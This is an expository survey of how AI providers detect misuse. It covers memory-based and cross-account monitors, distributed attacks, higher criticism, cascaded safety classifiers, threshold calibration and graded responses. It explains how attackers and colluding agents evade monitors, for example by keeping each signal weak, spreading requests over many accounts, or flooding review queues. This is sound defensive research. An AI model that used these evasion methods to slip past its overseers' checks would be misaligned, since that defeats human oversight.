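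Brown and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a buffer that keeps a user's 30 most suspicious queries, however old they are. A window of recent queries had failed when harmless ones pushed the suspicious ones out. Adding the buffer raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a fine-tuned guard model. Mixing in many harmless queries still increased the false positive rate. The buffer's threshold also needs to account for the length of the history, since the 30 most suspicious of 400 harmless queries will look more suspicious than 30 typical ones.

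Both designs can remember only what their first-stage scores pick out, so a message that looks ordinary may never enter the memory. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) instead has a language model keep a security record, separate from the agent's working memory, and update it during the task. Pramod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. The only monitor that caught it tracked how suspicion built up, while those that were just given more history missed it.

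Memory adds little when individual actions are suspicious enough to flag on their own. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a monitor that judges each action alone with one that also keeps a history. In coding tasks with one compromised agent, both cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 12%. The monitor without memory wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, though the agents usually recovered by trying again. Raising that monitor's threshold removed the false alarms but let the attack succeed 30% of the time.

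Neither monitor measurably reduced the attack's success rate when two agents colluded through actions that could each look harmless. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, 30% with the monitor that judged each action separately, and 34% with the one that kept a history.

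## Weak signals spread over many sources

A monitor that stores a user's earlier messages has to start again when the attacker opens a new account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their buffer of suspicious queries works only if the provider can trace an attacker's queries to one user. Any limit per account, machine or agent has the same weakness, because an attacker with enough of them can keep each one below the limit.

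### Why a limit per source fails

Suppose a system blocks any machine after 20 failed logins in an hour. A thousand machines that each try two passwords an hour make 2,000 guesses in that time, and none comes near the limit. A limit low enough to stop them would also block people who mistype a password twice.

Summing risk scores across accounts can reveal an attack that barely raises each account's score. Suppose an attack is spread over 400 accounts and raises each one's score by 0.2 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless accounts flags only 1.7% of the attacking ones. If the scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 20, and the attack raises it by 80, or four standard deviations. A threshold on the sum with a 1% false positive rate detects 95% of such attacks.

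In practice, the defender doesn't know which 400 accounts to add up. If they are hidden among 40,000 accounts, the sum over all of them has a standard deviation of 200. The same rise of 80 is then only 0.4 standard deviations, and the detection rate falls to 2.7%. One advantage of summing over all accounts is that dividing the same work among more accounts leaves the sum unchanged, provided each account's score rises in proportion to the work it does.

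### Password guessing at one laboratory

Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for attacks of this kind in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory records from 2005 to 2012, which cover 4,364 users and 2,243 servers. SSH is a protocol for remote login, and brute-forcing means trying one password after another. They first removed 7,476 machines that an ordinary limit would catch, because each had failed to log in at least 20 times on one server within an hour without ever succeeding.

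Their detector counts the failures in each block of 100 consecutive logins to the whole site, regardless of who is logging in. A fixed number of logins works better than a fixed period. Two failures in four logins and 25 failures in 50 give the same failure rate, but the first could easily be chance. Blocks also fill up faster during a rapid attack, so the detector reacts sooner.

Javed and Paxson wanted to measure how often honest users fail to log in, so they had to remove attackers from the records before they had a detector for them. They dropped every machine that had never logged in successfully, then looked for machines that failed almost every time and for automated scripts. In the cleaned records for 2005 to 2008, a block averaged 7 failures, with a standard deviation of 4.24.

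If each login had an independent 7% chance of failing, the standard deviation would be only 2.55. Real counts vary more because some users make more mistakes than others, and because someone who has forgotten a password will probably fail again. The beta-binomial distribution allows for this by drawing a new failure probability for each block. The extra variation is equivalent to a correlation of 0.018 between any two logins in a block, which nearly triples the variance.

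An attack raises the average count, and Javed and Paxson detect the change with CUSUM, the running sum that subtracts a baseline at each step. They wanted to detect attacks that add 10 failures per block, so they set the baseline at 12, halfway between the normal average and the average under such an attack. The beta-binomial model then gives the expected performance at each alarm threshold.

| Alarm threshold | Average blocks between false alarms | Average blocks to detect the attack |
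|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 | 7 |

They chose 20. The site filled about five blocks a day, so the model predicts one false alarm every two years, or about four over the period. (The paper gives two a year and 16 in total, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) On the cleaned records, the detector raised 12 false alarms. Real failures seem to cluster more than the model predicts, perhaps because one user's repeated failures in a day can span several blocks.

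Javed and Paxson estimate that an attacker could make about 45 guesses a day without detection. That limit applies to the whole site, no matter how many machines the attacker uses. It grows with harmless traffic, because a site with ten times as many logins would have ten times as many blocks in which to hide guesses.

#### Finding the participants

A high failure count means that an attack is probably under way, but it doesn't identify who is taking part. The second stage starts by removing the machine with the most failures and running the detector again, to check whether that machine alone caused the alarm. This step eliminated about three-quarters of the alarms.

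The next check uses each machine's login history. A machine's failed logins are probably typing errors if it has previously logged in under the same username or one that differs by a single character. Javed and Paxson then checked, partly by hand, whether the remaining machines tried the same servers or the same usernames, which they call coordination glue.

The detector flagged 99 periods, and nine were false alarms. In 62 of the other 90, the attacking machines shared a set of target servers, and in 25 they all tried the username "root", the standard administrator account. Javed and Paxson grouped the 90 periods into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 attacking machines. The longest attack lasted about a month and a half. Attackers broke in during two campaigns, and the laboratory apparently never noticed one of the two.

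A detector that counts each machine's failures on each server would have missed all 35 campaigns, partly because Javed and Paxson had already removed the machines it would catch. A better comparison is a detector that still judges each machine separately but counts its failures across the whole site. It would have found many of the campaigns, including one in which two machines each made over 20,000 attempts an hour.

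Javed and Paxson name three campaigns that would have escaped even this detector. In one, 1,734 machines averaged fewer than six attempts an hour each. In another, 88 machines tried only six usernames, all valid at the laboratory, so the attacker must have studied the target. The population-wide count was therefore needed for only a few campaigns, but one of them was the clearest case of a targeted attack. Nobody knows how many attacks the detector missed, because there was no independent list of attacks to check against.

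### Higher criticism

A site-wide count works when the attack is a noticeable share of all activity. If only a few accounts in a thousand are hostile, their effect on a total or an average is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Tippett's rule, which uses only the smallest p-value, fails if none of those accounts stands out. Higher criticism is a statistic for cases where both methods fail.

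The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended this from the 5% level to a whole range of levels, and took the largest excess. For n accounts with p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is

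HC = maximum over i of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

Here p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value and i/n is the share of accounts with a p-value at least that small. The search usually covers the lower half of the p-values.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts and finds the following numbers at three levels.

| p-value at or below | Accounts expected | Accounts found | Excess in standard deviations |
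|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 24 | 4.4 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |

If no other level gives a larger excess, HC is 4.4. The threshold has to allow for the search over many levels. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) found by simulation that HC for 1,000 harmless p-values exceeds 3.95 only 1% of the time, so a value of 4.4 is good evidence that some of this provider's accounts are hostile. The 3.95 threshold is for a version of HC that ignores p-values of 1/n or less, because the smallest ones make the statistic erratic. If they were included, the threshold would be 10.08. If the smallest p-value here is 0.0004, Tippett's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.33 and doesn't detect the hostile accounts.

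The advantage is clearer in a larger population. In one of Donoho and Jin's simulations, 0.1% of a million scores are hostile, and hostile scores average 2 standard deviations higher than harmless ones. At a 1% false positive rate, the sum of all the scores would detect the attack 37% of the time, and the highest score would detect it 15% of the time. But about 577 harmless accounts should score above 3.25, and the attack adds about 105 more, which is 4.4 times the standard deviation of the harmless count. Donoho and Jin ran the simulation 100 times and found that higher criticism did well at separating populations with hostile scores from those without.

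The attack is easiest to detect with a threshold above the average hostile score, because the number of harmless accounts falls faster than the number of hostile ones as the score rises. Above 2, the attack adds almost 480 accounts, but 22,750 harmless accounts also score that high, so the excess is only 3.2 standard deviations. Higher criticism selects a good threshold automatically, so the designer doesn't have to predict how many accounts are hostile or how strong their signals are.

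### The detection boundary

Some attacks are too rare and too weak for any test. To describe the limit, Donoho and Jin write the hostile share of n accounts as n^(−β) and the rise in each hostile score as √(2r ln n). A larger β means fewer hostile accounts, and a larger r means stronger signals. Detection is possible only if r is greater than

- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

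Above this boundary, both error rates of the best test approach zero as the population grows. Below it, the scores of a population with hostile accounts become indistinguishable from those of a harmless one, so even a likelihood ratio test designed with full knowledge of the attack does no better than chance. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without any knowledge of the attack. A test based on the highest score does equally well when β is at least ¾, but needs stronger signals when hostile accounts are more common.

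Among a million accounts, the formula gives a required rise of 3.1 standard deviations if 10 are hostile and 2.1 if 100 are. These figures are approximate because the formula describes the limit for very large populations. With 1,000 hostile accounts it gives zero, although no test could detect a rise close to zero among a million accounts.

*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended the theory to signals of varying strength and to scores that don't follow a normal distribution. Higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. In one class of cases, the detection boundary depends on the strongest signal that hostile accounts can produce, not on the average. An attacker then has to keep the signal from every account weak, since a few accounts with strong signals can expose the rest.

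Detecting an attack also requires less evidence than identifying the accounts behind it. In the example with a million accounts, about 680 score above 3.25, and about 106 of those are hostile. Blocking all 680 would shut out more than five harmless accounts for each hostile one and still miss nearly 900 hostile accounts.

The theory behind these thresholds assumes that accounts are independent, but real users are not. A software update or a news story can make thousands of people send unusual requests on the same day. Among 1,000 harmless accounts, an average of 50 have p-values of 0.05 or less, with a standard deviation of 6.9 if the accounts are independent. A correlation of 0.02 between accounts, about the same as between the laboratory's logins, raises the standard deviation to 32. A count of 90 such accounts would then be 1.3 standard deviations above average instead of 5.8. A provider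 therefore needs to set the threshold using whole days or weeks of real traffic, including unusual ones.

### Misuse of language models across accounts

Providers of language models already face attacks on this scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A single request could look like ordinary data analysis, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic linked accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Anthropic caught one campaign while it was still running, but published no miss rate or false positive rate.

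Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, measured both for a monitor that looks across accounts. They tested it on cyberattack exercises that an AI system had divided among agents in separate accounts. The monitor works in four steps:

1. An LLM judge scores each request for suspicion.
2. An embedding model turns the request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The monitor uses these to place the request in a cluster with similar ones from other users.
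3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests and adds up the highest scores.
4. If that sum passes a threshold, or the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, the judge reads the request together with related ones and decides whether to refuse it.

Clustering helps because it shrinks the population in which the attack has to stand out. In the earlier example of 400 hostile accounts among 40,000, suppose clustering puts all 400 in a group of 800. The rise of 80 is then 2.8 standard deviations of the group's sum. There are 50 groups of that size to check, so each needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, but detection still rises from 2.7% to 24%. With perfect clustering, the group would hold only the 400 hostile accounts, and detection would be 61%.

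The gains in the experiments were modest. The table compares the new monitor with one that uses the same judge but sees only the current conversation. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
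| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At the higher ratio, catching 85% of attacks meant refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations under the new monitor and 9.0% under the old one. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for 99% of requests because it seldom needed the second judgment.

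These false positive rates would be hard to accept in a real service. Refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations means about 400 refusals in a test stream of 27,200. A large provider also probably sees far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

Six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that superficial changes could scatter related requests over neighbouring clusters and delay the second judgment. The monitor now compares each request with several related clusters instead of one. It caught 82% of 644 sessions in which attackers tried to mislead the judge with false evidence of approval. It also became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as attackers repeated them, because people who are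 refused tend to try variants of the same prompt from other accounts. Some determined attackers could still hide evidence and complete parts of their tasks.

### What linking accounts costs

The first stage of the laboratory's detector counts failures per 100 logins without needing names or addresses. The second stage identifies the participants, which requires both, along with a record of each user's past logins. A provider could likewise examine identities only after a population-wide alarm, but it would still have to keep the data from before the alarm.

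The monitor for language models needs more, since it stores the text of suspicious requests and shows it to a judge assessing someone else. Some of that text will come from harmless users with sensitive questions. Keeping it longer doesn't always improve detection either. In the two-month exercise, ambiguous requests that stayed in memory too long caused many false alarms. But deleting records early helps patient attackers. One of the laboratory's campaigns stopped in December 2008 and resumed in April 2009, so a system that kept records for 30 days could not have connected the two parts.

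Linking accounts can also group unrelated people. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so if each unrelated pair has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching by coincidence, about 500 pairs will match. Many matches aren't coincidences, because families share payment cards and whole universities can share a network address. For this reason, Javed and Paxson cleared combinations of machine and username instead of whole machines. Attackers can also deliberately mix their requests with those of unrelated users. Anthropic describes a reseller that did this with distillation requests while running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Blocking the whole network would have cut off the unrelated customers too.

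At the laboratory, only 37 harmless machines were wrongly classed as attackers. The true number may be higher, because Javed and Paxson counted a machine as hostile if none of its logins succeeded during or after the attack, which would include an honest user who gave up. The history check also did much to keep the number low by clearing about 100 pairs of machine and username on a typical day with an attack. A provider of language models has no equally clear way to identify harmless users, because an ordinary past request doesn't show what someone intends in the way that a correct password shows who they are.

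Stricter identity checks make accounts harder to obtain in bulk, but everyone has to go through them. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because attackers had used these routes most, so much of the extra checking falls on students, researchers and small companies.

Attackers can also split their requests among several AI providers so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) reports that China-based companies did this and used intermediaries that hide information about users. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The laboratory's records suggest that sharing can work, since 16 of the 35 campaigns also appeared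 at one or more of four other sites, often from the same machines. The targeted campaign with six valid usernames appeared at none of them. If one company wrongly links a user to an attack, sharing may also cause that user to lose access to several services at once.

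## Thresholds, cascades and false alarms

A monitor that covers more traffic also processes more harmless exchanges, and harmful ones are usually a tiny share of the total. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, ten of them harmful, and its safety system flags 0.05% of all exchanges, or about 500. At most ten of those flags, or 2%, can be correct.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the share of cases that are harmful (h), the share of harmful cases that the system catches (c) and the false positive rate (f):

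precision = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

AUROC doesn't depend on h, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this for detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were under attack, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of an attack by about four, so its precision would be 80% on a test set that is half attacks. Abbasi and colleagues also audited 11 published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

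*Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites measurements on real user traffic in which one guard model with broad categories had a precision of 11.4% and a narrower one had 77.7%. It warns that such systems can rank differently on a test set where 44% of the texts are harmful.

### What a tight budget lets through

Raising the threshold improves precision, but the system starts missing weak attacks before strong ones. The table uses the earlier example, in which the system adds up normally distributed scores from five independent detectors. A strong attack raises each score by 2 standard deviations, and a weak one by 1. The last column assumes ten strong attacks in a million exchanges.

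| False positive rate | Strong attacks caught | Weak attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 46% | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | 88% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 0.001% | 58% | 2% | 37% |

This system has to let through 98% of weak attacks to make even a third of its flags correct. An attacker who can keep every score only slightly raised therefore benefits from the provider's reluctance to bother harmless users.

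Checking fewer cases can help if those still checked are more often harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 0.1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.4% if one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, but under 1% if one in 100,000 is. The paper suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a larger share.

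### How a cascade works

A cascade gets more out of a small false-alarm budget by separating suspicion from action:

1. A cheap detector scores every case.
2. If the score is below a low first threshold, the case passes.
3. Otherwise, a slower and more accurate detector examines it.
4. The system acts only if the second detector's score, or a combination of both scores, passes a second threshold.

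*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a layer that needed little compute quickly rejected most candidates. The average compute per case in a two-stage cascade is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of cases escalated to it.

In the million-exchange service, the first stage might escalate 5% of harmless exchanges and 95% of harmful ones. If the second stage flags 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives and 90% of the harmful ones, it processes about 50,000 exchanges and wrongly flags 500, or 0.05% of traffic. The cascade catches 86% of attacks (0.95 × 0.90). If the first stage had to refuse requests alone at the same 0.05% false positive rate, it would need a much higher threshold and, with normally distributed scores, would catch only half the attacks.

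The second stage checks only the cases that the first stage escalates. If an attacker finds a variant that the first stage escalates only 40% of the time, the cascade catches at most 40% of such attacks, however good the second stage is. When both stages have to flag a case, the cascade is equivalent to a unanimous vote, so an attacker can evade it by defeating either stage.

Reviewing a random sample of passed exchanges would rarely reveal this problem. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a team that reads 500 a day would find a harmful one about every 200 days, even if the first stage passed every harmful exchange. Testers need to run known attacks through the first stage and measure how many it escalates.

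A designer can instead send the second stage the cases that the first did not flag. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) compared the two arrangements on safety judgments about images and text. Using the second stage to confirm flags lowered the false positive rate to between 0.0% and 1.1%, but caught fewer harmful cases than the probe alone. Checking unflagged cases required running the second stage on 90% to 93% of traffic and still performed worse than the better of the two monitors alone.

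Other cascades escalate only uncertain cases. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a case goes to the next stage if its score falls within a set margin of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 covers scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 covers scores from 0 to 0.30 and accounts for most of the running time. A wider margin reduces misses but increases running time. When a score falls outside the margin, the first stage's decision stands, even if an attacker has manipulated the score to make that decision wrong.

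*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) chooses the escalation threshold on held-out data to guarantee a limit on either the share of cases escalated or the safety risk. It also warns that replacing a cheap detector's score with an expert's can make the system less safe. This happened in *SilentCall*'s (2026) test on 10,007 shell commands. A classifier alone caught every malicious command but flagged 16.35% of harmless ones. The smaller of two open-weight judges raised fewer false alarms than the larger, but cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had caught.

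### Anthropic's January 2026 system

Anthropic's system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics combines a cascade with a weighted average. Cunningham and colleagues built it in steps and had people attack each version (red-teaming). The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

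| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier checks the prompt, then judges the reply in the context of that prompt as the model writes it. It had less than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the older system, which judged prompts and replies separately. Four attacks on the older system got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. But these counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would do at least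 this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

Because the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of a newer version of it. The smaller one escalated about 10% of traffic, and compute fell by a factor of 5.4, partly because of newer models and a more efficient pipeline. The first stage then accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to read everything. Using a probe for the first stage removes most of that compute. In an example with open-weight models, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

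In the final system, the probe scores the exchange throughout the reply, using a moving average so that one odd token is unlikely to push the score past the first threshold. If the score passes that threshold, the classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system refuses if the weighted average of the probe and classifier logits passes the second threshold.

Averaging the logits keeps the probe's evidence instead of discarding it when the second stage takes over. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe and classifier also let through fewer attacks than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same exchanges, which probably makes the averages look slightly better than they are.

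The system uses less than one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needs, and Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%. In the trial on real traffic, it refused 0.05% of exchanges, or about one in 110 of those that the probe escalated. That is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system in 2025, but slightly above the two-stage cascade's rate. The 0.05% includes correct refusals as well as false alarms.

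In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming the final system, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. They found no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. At the two-stage cascade's vulnerability rate, fewer than two high-risk vulnerabilities would be expected in the same number of attempts, so the result doesn't establish that the final system is more robust. Participants in the bounty programme also failed to get the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools.

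Anthropic has kept the design in Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, which uses a probe followed by a second classifier to detect cybersecurity risks (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*).

### Calibrating a threshold

Schirmer and colleagues use harmless replies to calibrate the threshold for monitors that check a reply repeatedly and raise an alarm the first time a score crosses it. The calculation is the same as for p-values, so with 99 harmless replies and a 5% limit on false positives, the threshold must be set so that at most four of those replies raise an alarm. This keeps the false positive rate within 5% on average across possible calibration sets, but a particular set can still produce a threshold that is too low.

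A stricter method limits the chance of choosing such a threshold. If a share α of harmless cases exceeds some score, the chance that none of m calibration cases does is (1 − α)ᵐ. Gao calculates that a designer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident of a 5% limit on false alarms, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The same formula gives nearly 6,000 cases for a limit of 0.05%. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, which may be too high to catch many harmful cases.

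Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent cases. On a benchmark of browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration, too few even for a 10% limit, and therefore set no threshold. Without a threshold, the monitor could not raise any alarms, so it raised no false ones.

A well-calibrated threshold may still catch few attacks. In Gao's test, a monitor that combined a probe with a text classifier had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of high-stakes prompts at the threshold set for a 5% false positive limit. In the encrypted-traffic study, the combination with the best F1 caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate. Choosing a detector by its AUROC can also mean picking the worse one. When Gao trained a monitor specifically for low false positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% limit it caught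 81% of target cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms.

#### One harmless population and another

Calibration works only if the harmless cases used for it resemble those in deployment. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) wrongly flagged 2.9% to 6.1% of general instructions, depending on the underlying model, but no mathematics or programming prompts. A team that tested it only on mathematics would expect no false alarms but get tens of thousands per million ordinary requests.

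The refusal rate on real traffic can also be lower than the rate a threshold was set to produce. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and it refused only 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The rate for chemists or biologists can therefore be much higher even when the overall rate is low.

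Gao checked whether chance could explain why a probe with a 10% false-alarm limit raised false alarms in 18.7% of test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of so many false alarms would have been under 0.2%. False alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% setting, a text-only monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the messaging app Slack, so its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

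Precision also depends on how many harmless sessions resemble attacks. Changing that number moved the precision of Abbasi and colleagues' detector from 3.9% to 11.7%, even though the share of sessions under attack stayed at 2%.

The best calibration data is usually recent traffic from the service. Labels matter little when harm is very rare. If only ten exchanges in a million are harmful, a threshold that flags 0.05% of all exchanges has a false positive rate between 0.049% and 0.05%. On a benchmark where harm is common, designers need labelled harmless examples, as *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* points out. But attackers can influence live traffic. If the system keeps adjusting its threshold to hold the flag rate constant, a flood of high-scoring requests will push the threshold up and let lower-scoring attacks through.

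### Graded responses

With a single threshold, every flagged case gets the same response. If that response is a block, the threshold has to be high enough to justify blocking. A system with several responses can use milder ones on weaker evidence.

With ten harmful exchanges in a million, the odds against harm are about 100,000 to 1. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a user, then under the expected-cost rule the system should block when the likelihood ratio exceeds 100. A response that prevents the same harm but is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user is justified at a likelihood ratio of 10. For example, calling a customer back before a large transfer only delays a genuine transfer, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes that such callbacks may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls.

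Logging has almost no immediate effect on the user, so it can have the lowest threshold. In the five-detector example, a threshold that logs 5% of harmless traffic would also log 72% of weak attacks, while blocking at a 0.001% false positive rate would stop only 2%. But logs can help prevent attacks only after a person or an automated system analyses them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests.

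#### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a response between logging and refusal. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and few services could refuse outright that often. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges in the January system, because a session can contain many exchanges and the classifiers covered more topics.

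Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifier's threshold low enough to catch requests that were probably harmless, and calls this extra range a safety margin. The margin protects against weak attacks, because a harmful request will still trigger the classifier if the attack lowers its score only slightly. Some jailbreaks work only on requests within the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

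The boundaries depend on policy as well as scores. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Its classifiers are meant to block the two most dangerous, which include penetration testing, a normal part of many security professionals' work. They also block a large share of the third category, low-risk requests that could serve attack or defence. They are meant to allow the fourth, which includes debugging and secure coding.

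Some users disliked this caution. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Fable 5.1 kept a wide margin. Anthropic reports that it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

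Graded responses can give an attacker more information than a single cut-off, because each visible response reveals a different range of scores. Anthropic initially made one set of Fable 5's safeguards invisible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones could be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives. It then called this the wrong trade-off, apologised and made the fallback visible. Silent logging avoids much of this conflict because it doesn't change the answer the user receives.

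#### The load on reviewers

Human review can correct both wrongful blocks and doubtful passes, but it is the hardest response to scale. At five minutes a case, 500 flags a day take about 42 hours, a full day's work for five or six people. If a service handled a million exchanges a day, reviewing the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates would mean 55,000 reviews a day and require more than 570 people. At that volume, human review can only be the last stage of a cascade.

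Software can help reviewers decide which alarms to read first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) presents a method that ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false. It was tested on 4,054 alarms from monitors of AI agents, of which 638 (16%) were false. When reviewers could check only the top 5% of the ranking, the method found 42.4% more false alarms than an earlier one. But in the million-exchange service, at least 98% of alarms are false, so the reviewers' main problem is finding the few true ones.

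A limit on reviews also acts as a threshold. If reviewers can read only the 500 highest-scoring cases a day, an attacker who submits 250 conspicuous requests can push 250 other cases out of the queue. Limiting how many places one account or group of similar requests can take makes this harder. A milder automatic response can cover the cases that reviewers don't reach.
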